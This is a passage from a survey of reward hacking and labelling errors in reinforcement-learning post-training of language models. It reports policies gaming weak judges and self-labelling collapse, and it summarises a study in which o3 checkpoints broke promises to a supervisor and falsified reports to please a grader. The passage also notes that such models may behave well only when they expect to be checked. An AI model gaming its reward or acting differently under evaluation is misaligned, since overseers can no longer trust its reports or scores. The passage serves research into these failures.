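A large gap between the training reward and the independent standard can also be harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on programming problems whose incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs. The training reward was about 8 points too high, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps.

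### Overoptimization in 2022

Anthropic's overtrained models of 2022 added stock reassurance to their answers and could also respond too harshly to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues reported both faults from reading examples and did not measure how common they were. But they had crowdworkers compare snapshots of their policies from different points in training, and one comparison shows how much the choice of standard matters.

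The policy had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and crowdworkers rated it as less and less harmless in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming evasive. The annotators who produced its training labels had chosen the less harmful response, which often meant rewarding a refusal to engage, whereas the new evaluators were told to prefer a thoughtful answer when both responses were equally harmless. The same policy kept improving on a separate scale that rated harmfulness from 0 to 4, so whether it was getting worse depended on which human standard the researchers applied.

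Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this ambiguity in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward during reinforcement learning followed

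$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the results, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The curve peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and then falls, although the smaller model's score keeps increasing. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their policies could train for longer before getting worse. The peak is sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of about 20 to about 106, and raises the true reward there from 1.8 to 3.1.

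### Weak and strong judges on medical and science questions

Rubric judges show a similar pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts, and separately on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then scored the same responses using the same rubrics.

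The researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and found the criteria that the training judge marked as met at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. They counted the judge's new decision as wrong only if all three reference models rejected it, so their figures are probably too low.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that were wrong |
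|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of new credits that were wrong could have risen from 39% to 65% without the policy producing wrong credits any faster. Suppose it gains 100 new credits early in training, 39 of them wrong. If it later gains only 60, because most of the genuine improvements are used up, another 39 wrong ones would make up 65%. Either way, most of the new credits the judge was giving by the end were not for real improvement. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off.

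The results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316. The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no sign of when to stop training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the smaller one.

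Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35% it gave credit for something the response had left unstated, and in 29% it matched the topic but not the specific claim. This mix hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, though the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. The policy therefore seems to have produced more of the responses that the judge had misjudged from the beginning, rather than finding a new way to exploit it. *MetaRubric* (2026) also reports credit for unstated content, under the name "vacuous credit", in medical tasks with text and images.

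Some problems remained even with the strong judge. The three reference models preferred the policy trained with the strong medical judge to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things that a response should contain and only 9% was on errors or unwanted content, so a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would still have rewarded long answers with more mistakes.

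In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained policy covered more of its rubric than the untrained model across the tests, but did worse on physicians' criteria not used in its training. In one medical emergency, for example, it wrote 2,165 characters of other material before telling the user to call 911.

The verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, which have their own biases. But such judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is fairly convincing. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, which weakens the evidence. Their panel can also be wrong, though it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

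### A reference judge with the same weakness

In the medical runs, a stronger judge was enough to expose the weaker one's mistakes. It was not enough in one case that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers then used each one to train three small policies for up to 1,200 steps.

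All the policies eventually got nearly the highest possible reward from their own judge. With judges that did not reason, the reference score rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

Agreement with the reference before training did not predict which judges would succeed. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 100 when two judges always agree.

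| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference score of the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

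The responses themselves weaken these results as an argument for reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 responses from the most successful policy, and all of them followed a formula that misled the judge into giving a high score without doing what the user had asked. The reference judge also gave these responses high scores, and several rewrites of its instructions, including some aimed at this pattern, did not help.

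The formula also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. On creative writing, this 8-billion-parameter policy won 89.6% of the time, a higher rate than Gemini 2.5's. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs, came close to OpenAI's o3 on creative writing and difficult prompts.

The reference in this experiment was not really independent, because every judge had learned from it. The judges whose policies deceived the reference had also learned to imitate its reasoning, and they probably picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. An exploit that works on such a judge is therefore likely to work on the reference too. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B. A second measure can reveal only the mistakes it doesn't share with the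 labeller, so a small gap between two related judges is weak evidence that the policy is good.

Other policies have ended up with even simpler outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe training runs on mathematics in which a judge passed or failed each answer. In five of ten runs the policy collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge passed, and this behavior was established within about 170 steps. In another experiment, 94% of the policy's outputs became one stock phrase. An answer key exposes such failures immediately, but essays and advice have no answer key, so someone has to read the responses.

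### Checkers that have an answer key

Judging is easier when the labeller only has to compare an answer with a key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied rule-based checkers, which compare final answers by fixed rules, and generative checkers, which are language models that reason in writing before giving a verdict. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematical answers the rules accepted were right, but the rules missed 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, the rules missed 42% to 65% of right answers.

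The generative checker was meant to recover those missed answers, so it checked only answers the rules had rejected. It could therefore correct false negatives, but each wrong answer it accepted added a false positive. On fixed data, it handled many of the complex cases that the rules got wrong. During training, however, the policy learned to exploit a checker that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, and the reward diverged from true correctness at around step 450. The rule-based checker held learning back by rejecting right answers, but the policy did not learn to exploit it.

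In the same study, the policy did not exploit a discriminative checker, which outputs a verdict without writing anything. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that judges did worst when they did not reason, but the tasks are different. Comparing an answer with a key requires little reasoning, and a checker that writes out its reasoning gives the policy's text more opportunities to influence the verdict. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited both kinds of judge, and the reasoning judges' failures were just harder to notice.

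*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with rule-based and model-based checkers. It found that either kind worked on competition problems with numerical answers, but that a strong model-based checker became very important when the answers were hard to verify.

### Drift and stale reward models

A labeller's error rate is an average over the responses it judges, so it changes when the responses change. The responses can change because the policy learns to exploit the labeller's errors, but also because the policy improves. Suppose a labeller passes 5% of answers with obvious mistakes and 50% of those with subtle ones. If 20% of the policy's wrong answers contain subtle mistakes and the rest contain obvious ones, the labeller passes 14% of all wrong answers. Once the policy has stopped making most of the obvious mistakes and 80% of its wrong answers contain subtle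 ones, the labeller passes 41%.

That increase does not necessarily indicate a problem. If the share of wrong answers fell from 60% to 20% over the same period, the judge wrongly passed about 8% of all responses both before and after. The signal is still weaker, because a wrong answer is now much more likely to earn the same reward as a right one.

Reward models also become outdated as the policy changes during training. Bai and colleagues took the harmlessness pairs for their reward model from the starting policy, and expected these to resemble the policy's outputs at least early in reinforcement learning. They also noted that a reward model's scores become less well calibrated at high values. Training moves the policy towards those values, so the scores are least reliable for the outputs it produces by the end.

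Gupta and Joshi cite two measurements of this decline, both on reward models that score individual steps of a solution. In one study, the reward model lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. In the other, researchers rephrased the trained policy's responses without changing their content, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that this share of the gain came from phrasing.

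Drift is still mostly a hypothesis for checkers that have an answer key or a test suite. Gupta and Joshi's main evidence for it comes from a judge that had no answer key and was not used in reinforcement learning. The programming tests' errors did not grow over 800 steps, which is evidence that drift does not always happen.

### When the policy labels its own responses

Shared mistakes are hardest to avoid when the policy and the judge are the same model. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right, and a judge passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the policy's, a pass raises the probability that an answer is right from 60% to 86%. But if the judge is the same model and makes the same mistakes, it may also pass 80% of the wrong answers. A pass is then no evidence that an answer is right, and the probability stays at 60%.

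Yuan and colleagues popularized this arrangement in 2024 with self-rewarding language models. A model writes several responses to each prompt, judges them itself, trains on the resulting preferences with DPO, and repeats. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) notes that Yuan and colleagues showed improvement for only three rounds. In its own test of a self-judging Llama model, the length-corrected win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 20.3% after the first round to 21.8% after the second, then fell to 16.9% after the third. The test used the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the drop.

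One explanation is that the policy improves while its ability to judge does not. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes one response, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgements and trains on those grades. This can make the judge more consistent, but the same model still writes the answers, judges them and grades the judgements, so it gets no outside information.

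Majority voting is a simpler form of self-labelling that researchers can check against an answer key when it is used on mathematics problems. The policy answers a problem several times, and every response that gives the most common answer gets a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters this way on about 17,000 problems. On three competition benchmarks, it at first matched or beat a policy trained with the answer key. Then its accuracy fell while its measured reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report one run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He, Zuo and colleagues also varied the training settings for five kinds of self-generated reward and found that nearly all eventually made the policy worse. Even the most stable combination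 collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Part of the decline follows from how the rewards work. In an earlier study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. If the policy gives many different wrong answers to a hard problem, most of them don't match the wrong majority answer and so correctly earn no reward. As the policy becomes more consistent, more of its responses match the majority answer. Once all of them do, every response earns a reward, and the rewards are right only on problems where the majority answer is right. Reward accuracy can therefore fall sharply even if the majority answers stay as accurate as they were.

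He and colleagues also worked out what the training aims at. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective changes it to $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This formula does not include correctness, so if the majority answer stays the same, repeated updates push $p$ towards 1 whether that answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had proved a similar result. He et al. saw the same tendency when they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was right on only three problems. On the other 22, it only increased the model's confidence in the answer that was already most likely.

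But this sharpening alone should not make accuracy collapse. If every problem ended at its initial majority answer, the policy would be as accurate as majority voting was at the start, which is usually better than a single attempt. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation for the collapse. A parameter that affects only one problem gets a training signal from that problem alone, while a parameter that shifts all the answers in the same direction, for instance towards a particular number, gets a signal from every problem and so grows fastest. In the extreme, the policy gives the same answer to every problem. Removing one such shared direction prevented this kind of collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In a neural network, however, the instability moved to another shared direction after the first was removed.

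This account fits an odd result from He and colleagues. Training on 512 or more problems caused collapse, but training on 32 or 128 did not. The policy even improved on competition problems after training on 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong. With so few problems, the model's overall behaviour changed much less, so wrong labels did only local damage. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) similarly argues that whether majority votes can replace an answer key depends on whether their errors share a component across problems, not on how many votes are wrong.

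How soon a policy collapses also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training with majority-vote rewards stayed stable on mathematics for a small Qwen model specialized in the subject, but it made a Llama model worse on mathematics and a general Qwen model worse on science. Rewarding the model's own confidence was less stable and failed even for the specialized model after about 200 steps.

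Some of the harm may not show up in average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that three models trained on labels they had generated themselves lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, although their accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

Self-judging works better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A study by He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so anyone can check an answer in seconds. The policy wrote an expression and then, in a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct, and these judgements served as its rewards. Their accuracy dropped at around step 200, apparently because the policy had begun to exploit its own judgement, but it then recovered and stayed above 0.5. The share of puzzles that the policy actually solved rose throughout.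 It is unclear how far this result carries over to medical advice or essays, where recognizing a good answer takes much of the knowledge needed to write one.

### Policies that favour what the grader rewards

In all of these runs, the policy could have found the labeller's mistakes by trial and error, without any concept of a labeller. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training also makes a model act on what it believes its grader will reward, which they call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

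Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of a model false beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of what each was told the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader must affect behavior more than beliefs about the leadership.

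The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
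|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, which involved falsifying reports, and in choices of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, where the late checkpoint also sided with the grader against users. The effect of conflicts between users and the leadership changed comparatively little across checkpoints, which suggests that later checkpoints were not simply absorbing the documents better.

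Højmark and colleagues do not report how often o3's graders were wrong, and they invented the grader's preferences in their documents, so the result doesn't show that inaccurate labels cause reward-seeking. A perfectly accurate grader might also produce it, since predicting the grader's preferences earns a high reward whether or not the grader is accurate. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

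A policy that learns only by trial and error has to produce a rewarded mistake before training can reinforce it, which is why rare triggers often go unexploited. A reward-seeking policy, however, could act on a labelling error that it had only read about or inferred. Such a policy also makes evaluations less reliable. If it recognizes the second measure as another grader, it may behave well because it expects a check, and a narrow gap between the two scores would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects none.

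## Tests of remedies

Most remedies for labelling errors address a single kind of error. For instance, calibration corrects a labeller's probabilities, while a corrected loss compensates for randomly flipped labels. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested nearly every remedy in their survey against just one kind of error. Only seven studies had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.

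### Training a labeller to state better probabilities

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write out the probability that response B is better than response A. They compared two ways of spending 50,000 annotations. The first put ten annotations on each of 5,000 pairs, and the model learned to write the resulting share of votes. The second put one annotation on each of 50,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning gave the model the reward

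$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the annotation favours B and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score turned into a reward. The model earns the most by stating the true share of votes, even though it sees only one vote per pair. The table shows the results for Gemma on 1,000 new pairs.

| Method | Agreement with the majority | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
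| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Token probabilities, temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Trained on shares of votes | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, gave the lowest ECE except on Qwen, where reinforcement learning reached 0.102 compared with 0.153 for temperature scaling. Reinforcement learning gave the best Brier score, mostly because the model picked the majority's choice more often. A reward based on log loss did worse than the Brier reward on both models.

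The annotations came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. Since the training and test labels share this source, part of the gain in agreement may reflect patterns specific to Gemini's labels. The fine-tuned Gemma's labels matched the human annotations in the PandaLM dataset 73.2% of the time. Li and colleagues did not train a policy with either labeller.

### A calibrated judge as the reward

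Agnihotri and Kapoor trained policies from Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. At each of 100 steps, the model generated eight answers to each of 32 problems, and they updated it using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The reward was the decision model's probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers averaged it over both orders of the options and corrected it with Platt scaling, which they had fitted on 1,024 answers and kept fixed during training. The decision model had no access to the answer key. Other runs took the reward from the answer key, a coin flip, or the token-probability judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model.

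The token-probability judge's probabilities were also averaged over the two orders and corrected using the same 1,024 answers. The comparison between the judges therefore tests the decision model's specially trained output layer. It does not test the value of calibrating a judge, because no run used uncorrected probabilities.

| Reward | MATH-500 after 50 steps | MATH-500 after 100 steps | On-policy ECE | On-policy Brier score |
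|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% | 72.2% | – | – |
| Coin flip | 71.2% | 72.8% | – | – |
| Token-probability judge | 74.8% | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| Decision model | 73.9% | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 74.4% | 76.9% | – | – |

With the decision model as the reward, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with the answer key as the reward (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −1.8 to 1.5 points). A coin-flip reward barely helped, so the improvement came from the decision model's reward, not from training alone. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. The policy also learned to reason at greater length, as it did with the answer key, and its answers grew from 837 tokens to about 1,050.

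The policy showed no sign of exploiting the decision model. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. The calibration also held for a new policy's answers, although it was fitted on answers from four other models.

It is unclear whether the decision model is better than the token-probability judge. The decision model led by 1.3 points after 100 steps (p = 0.16) but trailed by 0.9 points halfway through training. Each reward was tested in only one training run, and scoring the same checkpoint twice gave results almost a point apart. The judges were also far larger than the policy, so training may simply have transferred ability from a stronger model to a weaker one.

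### Why better calibration brought little extra accuracy

The answer key, which is close to a perfect reward for this task, beat the token-probability judge by only 1.4 points, so a better judge could have helped only a little. The confidence intervals extended about 1.8 points either way, so the experiment could not reliably detect even a 1.4-point advantage.

A better ranking also could not help the policy in the 57% of groups where all eight answers were right or all were wrong. In the remaining groups, the two judges often agreed on which answers were better. When exactly one answer was right, the decision model ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the token-probability judge 52.3%, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

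Much of the difference in ECE came from an error that GRPO partly removes. The token-probability judge's average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's true accuracy. This gap accounts for most of the judge's ECE of 0.141, since ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average probability and average accuracy. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any underestimate shared by all the answers to a problem. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the judge mainly undervalued correct answers, so the underestimate was not fully shared. The remaining error narrows the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which weakens the signal without reversing it.

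Platt scaling itself hardly changed the training signal from the decision model. For two answers with raw probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives corrected values of 0.85 and 0.06, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.79. For the token-probability judge, it gives 0.69 and 0.08, and the gap shrinks to 0.60. The judge's probabilities become more accurate on average, but the contrast that drives GRPO becomes a quarter smaller.

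Calibration failed in a second experiment, on 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved at most three times in eight. Many groups contained no right answer there, so Agnihotri and Kapoor added partial credit:

$$r = q + (1-q)\,\tfrac12\,g.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the final answer is correct, and $g$ is the expected share of the solution's steps that come before the first error. After 50 training steps, the policy trained on this reward scored 74.1% on MATH-500, and one trained on the answer key scored 75.3%, a difference that was not significant. After 25 training steps, however, the answer-key policy had already reached 75.0%, while the other had hardly improved.

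The judge's average stated probability on these problems was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were right. With partial credit included, right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. That gap of 0.32 is about a third as large as the one the answer key gives. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the correction on about 100 hard answers, but they haven't trained a policy that way. A refit that mainly lowers the probabilities would lower the rewards for right answers too, so it might not widen the gap.

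The partial credit did contain useful information. For 800 failed answers, the policy restarted from just before the step the judge flagged as wrong, and again from just after it. It reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when it restarted before the flagged step and 6.9% when it restarted after. With randomly chosen steps there was no drop. Adding partial credit to the answer key gave the best score of the three runs, 75.7%, but again the difference was not significant.

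*Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) tested soft feedback in a much simpler setting, without training any model. An agent kept a weight for each of 11 prompting strategies and updated it after an evaluator compared the strategy's result with a baseline. In the ordinary version, a win multiplied the weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplied it by 0.96. In the calibrated version, the evaluator gave a probability $c$ that the strategy's result was better, and the agent added $0.08(2c-1)$ to the weight. A probability near 0.5 therefore had almost no effect, and about 31% of the probabilities were between 0.4 and 0.6.

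Liu measured how much the final weights for one kind of task depended on earlier practice with another. The calibrated version reduced this dependence by 20% in one direction and 49% in the other. When the ordinary version also treated wins and losses alike, as the calibrated version did, the reductions were only 14% and 21%, so part of the original reduction came from that equal treatment. The experiment used five random seeds and did not test whether the agent's answers improved. The paper also contradicts itself about which model was the evaluator and how large the main effect was.

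### Correcting the loss for random flips

If a labeller reverses its verdicts at random, and the developer knows how often, a change to the training loss can cancel the effect on average. Let $\ell(y)$ be the loss for the correct label and $\ell(-y)$ the loss for the reversed one, and suppose each label is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. The aim is a corrected loss $\hat\ell$ that equals the loss on the correct label when averaged over the flips:

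$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(y) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-y) = \ell(y), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(-y) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(y) = \ell(-y).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, removes $\hat\ell(-y)$ and leaves

$$\hat\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-y)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Training applies this formula to whichever label the data contains. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the loss for the given label has a weight of 1.33, and the loss for the opposite label has a weight of −0.33.

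For a labeller that flips 20% of its verdicts, this is the same, under the reward model's log loss, as replacing a hard label of 1 with 1.33 and a hard label of 0 with −0.33. The average of these targets matches the rate at which readers prefer A, although the targets themselves are not probabilities. If readers prefer A 80% of the time, 68% of the labels name A, and the average target is $0.68 \times 1.33 - 0.32 \times 0.33 = 0.80$.

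Label smoothing, a common alternative, uses soft labels of 0.8 and 0.2, much like the clamping in *Constitutional AI*. It limits overconfidence but doesn't correct flipped labels. In the same example, the average target becomes 0.61, which is further from 0.80 than the uncorrected labels' average of 0.68.

The corrected loss increases the variance of the targets. The two possible targets are now $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ apart, or 1.67 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For two responses of nearly equal quality, this raises the variance of a target from 0.25 to 0.69. The reward model therefore still needs 2.8 times as many labels as it would without flips, because the correction fixes the average target but can't restore the information lost to flips. The correction is also risky with little data, because the corrected loss on a single pair falls without limit as the score gap grows.

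Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied this loss to direct preference optimization. For a simplified policy with $d$ parameters trained on $n$ pairs, they prove that the shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate $\varepsilon$ as known in their theory, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation. They also trained language models on film-review text and on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping some preference labels, which is exactly the kind of error their formula assumes. They report that the corrected loss withstood the flips better than ordinary DPO or label smoothing.

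*Noise-corrected GRPO* does the same for judges that pass or fail single responses. If $\tilde r$ is the judge's reward, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}, \qquad J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}.$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so if it doesn't also divide by the standard deviation, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. When $J$ is the same for every problem, as in these experiments, this is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty.

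With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives added to its rewards, a small Llama model scored 53.0% on grade-school maths without the correction and 68.5% with it, higher than the 65.7% it scored with error-free rewards. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularization. Another possibility is that the original settings kept the policy too close to its starting point, and the correction helped by making updates larger.

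The correction also raised accuracy with real reward models, by 2.3 to 6.7 points on the same maths problems and by 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming. The researchers estimated the error rates on a fifth of the maths training set, about 1,500 examples, after making half the answers wrong by changing numbers in them. A policy's own mistakes are probably harder to spot than these altered numbers, so the estimated false positive rates may be too low.

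When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rescaling the rewards has no effect. The researchers therefore also replaced the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be if the rewards had no errors. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by 2.7 points with one reward model and 2.8 with another. Rescaling alone changed accuracy by −3.7 and +0.8 points, although the paper's own algebra shows that it leaves every advantage unchanged. Those differences must come from chance or from details of the implementation, and the full method's gains are smaller than the 3.7-point drop.

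### Where loss correction fails

Loss correction depends on the errors being random. Gupta and Joshi describe a related method by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false negative rate. It estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. The method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with added errors that depended on an answer's format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. But on Zhu and Kang's data, where the wrong answer keys match the model's own mistakes, the method failed even with the true error rates.

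In such data, $J$ is negative for the problems whose keys are wrong, but the average $J$ is still positive if most keys are right. Dividing by this average makes every update larger, including the ones that push the policy towards its mistakes.

Errors also tend to occur together within a group of answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that when rule-based checkers reject correct answers, it is mostly for a few formatting reasons, and that answers to the same problem tend to share a format. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight answers to a problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. Correlated errors would distort the estimated standard deviation in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which assumes that errors are independent. None of the corrections in the survey has been tested against an error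 that the policy could learn to trigger.

### Reordering and filtering pairs

Labellers make more mistakes on close pairs, so Lin and colleagues changed which pairs the reward model learns from and in what order. In the first stage of their method, Curriculum-RLAIF, they prompt a model to write one good response and one bad one, and take the good one as the winner without using a labeller. The next two stages pair an ordinary response with a bad one and then with a good one. Only the last stage pairs two ordinary responses and uses a labeller, Llama-3.3-70B, to choose the winner, so the labeller judges just a quarter of the pairs.

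The assumed winners were sometimes wrong. GPT-4o disagreed with 11% to 15% of them when the small Gemma-1-2B wrote the responses, and 1% to 3% when Qwen2.5-32B did.

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model and then a policy for three base models and three tasks. With GPT-4o as the judge, their policies beat the starting policies 4 to 9 percentage points more often than policies from ordinary RLAIF did. The table shows the win rates for Gemma, including runs that used the same pairs in a different order.

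| Training data for the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLAIF | 83% | 86% | 80% |
| Curriculum pairs, easy to hard | 92% | 93% | 88% |
| Curriculum pairs, stages in random order | 85% | 85% | 82% |
| Curriculum pairs, hard to easy | 82% | 81% | 75% |

Training on the curriculum pairs with the stages in random order worked about as well as ordinary RLAIF, so nearly all the gain came from the order. This makes it doubtful that the method works by reducing labelling errors. The order may matter because the last pairs a reward model is trained on influence it most, and the close pairs at the end of the curriculum resemble what it scores during reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues repeated the main comparison five times, but they give no margins of error for the runs that changed the order. GPT-4o was also the only judge of the policies.

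Another approach is to discard suspect labels. Pan and colleagues look for responses whose labels disagree with those of similar responses, using optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. The cost of matching a labelled example $i$ to the reward model's prediction for example $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $z$ is a numerical representation of the text, $r_i$ the given label and $\hat r_j$ the prediction. A match is cheap when the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. The method matches only a fixed share of the examples, ideally one minus the error rate, and trains on those. The rest, which are the most expensive to match, have no influence.

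Pan and colleagues flipped some of the labels in three datasets and measured the reward model's mean squared error on clean test labels. Compared with ordinary training, filtering lowered the error from 0.083 to 0.063, from 0.120 to 0.107 and from 0.089 to 0.057. They then trained policies with GRPO. On three safety tests scored from 0 to 1, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, a Qwen policy improved by 0.02 to 0.05 and a Llama policy by 0.01 to 0.04.

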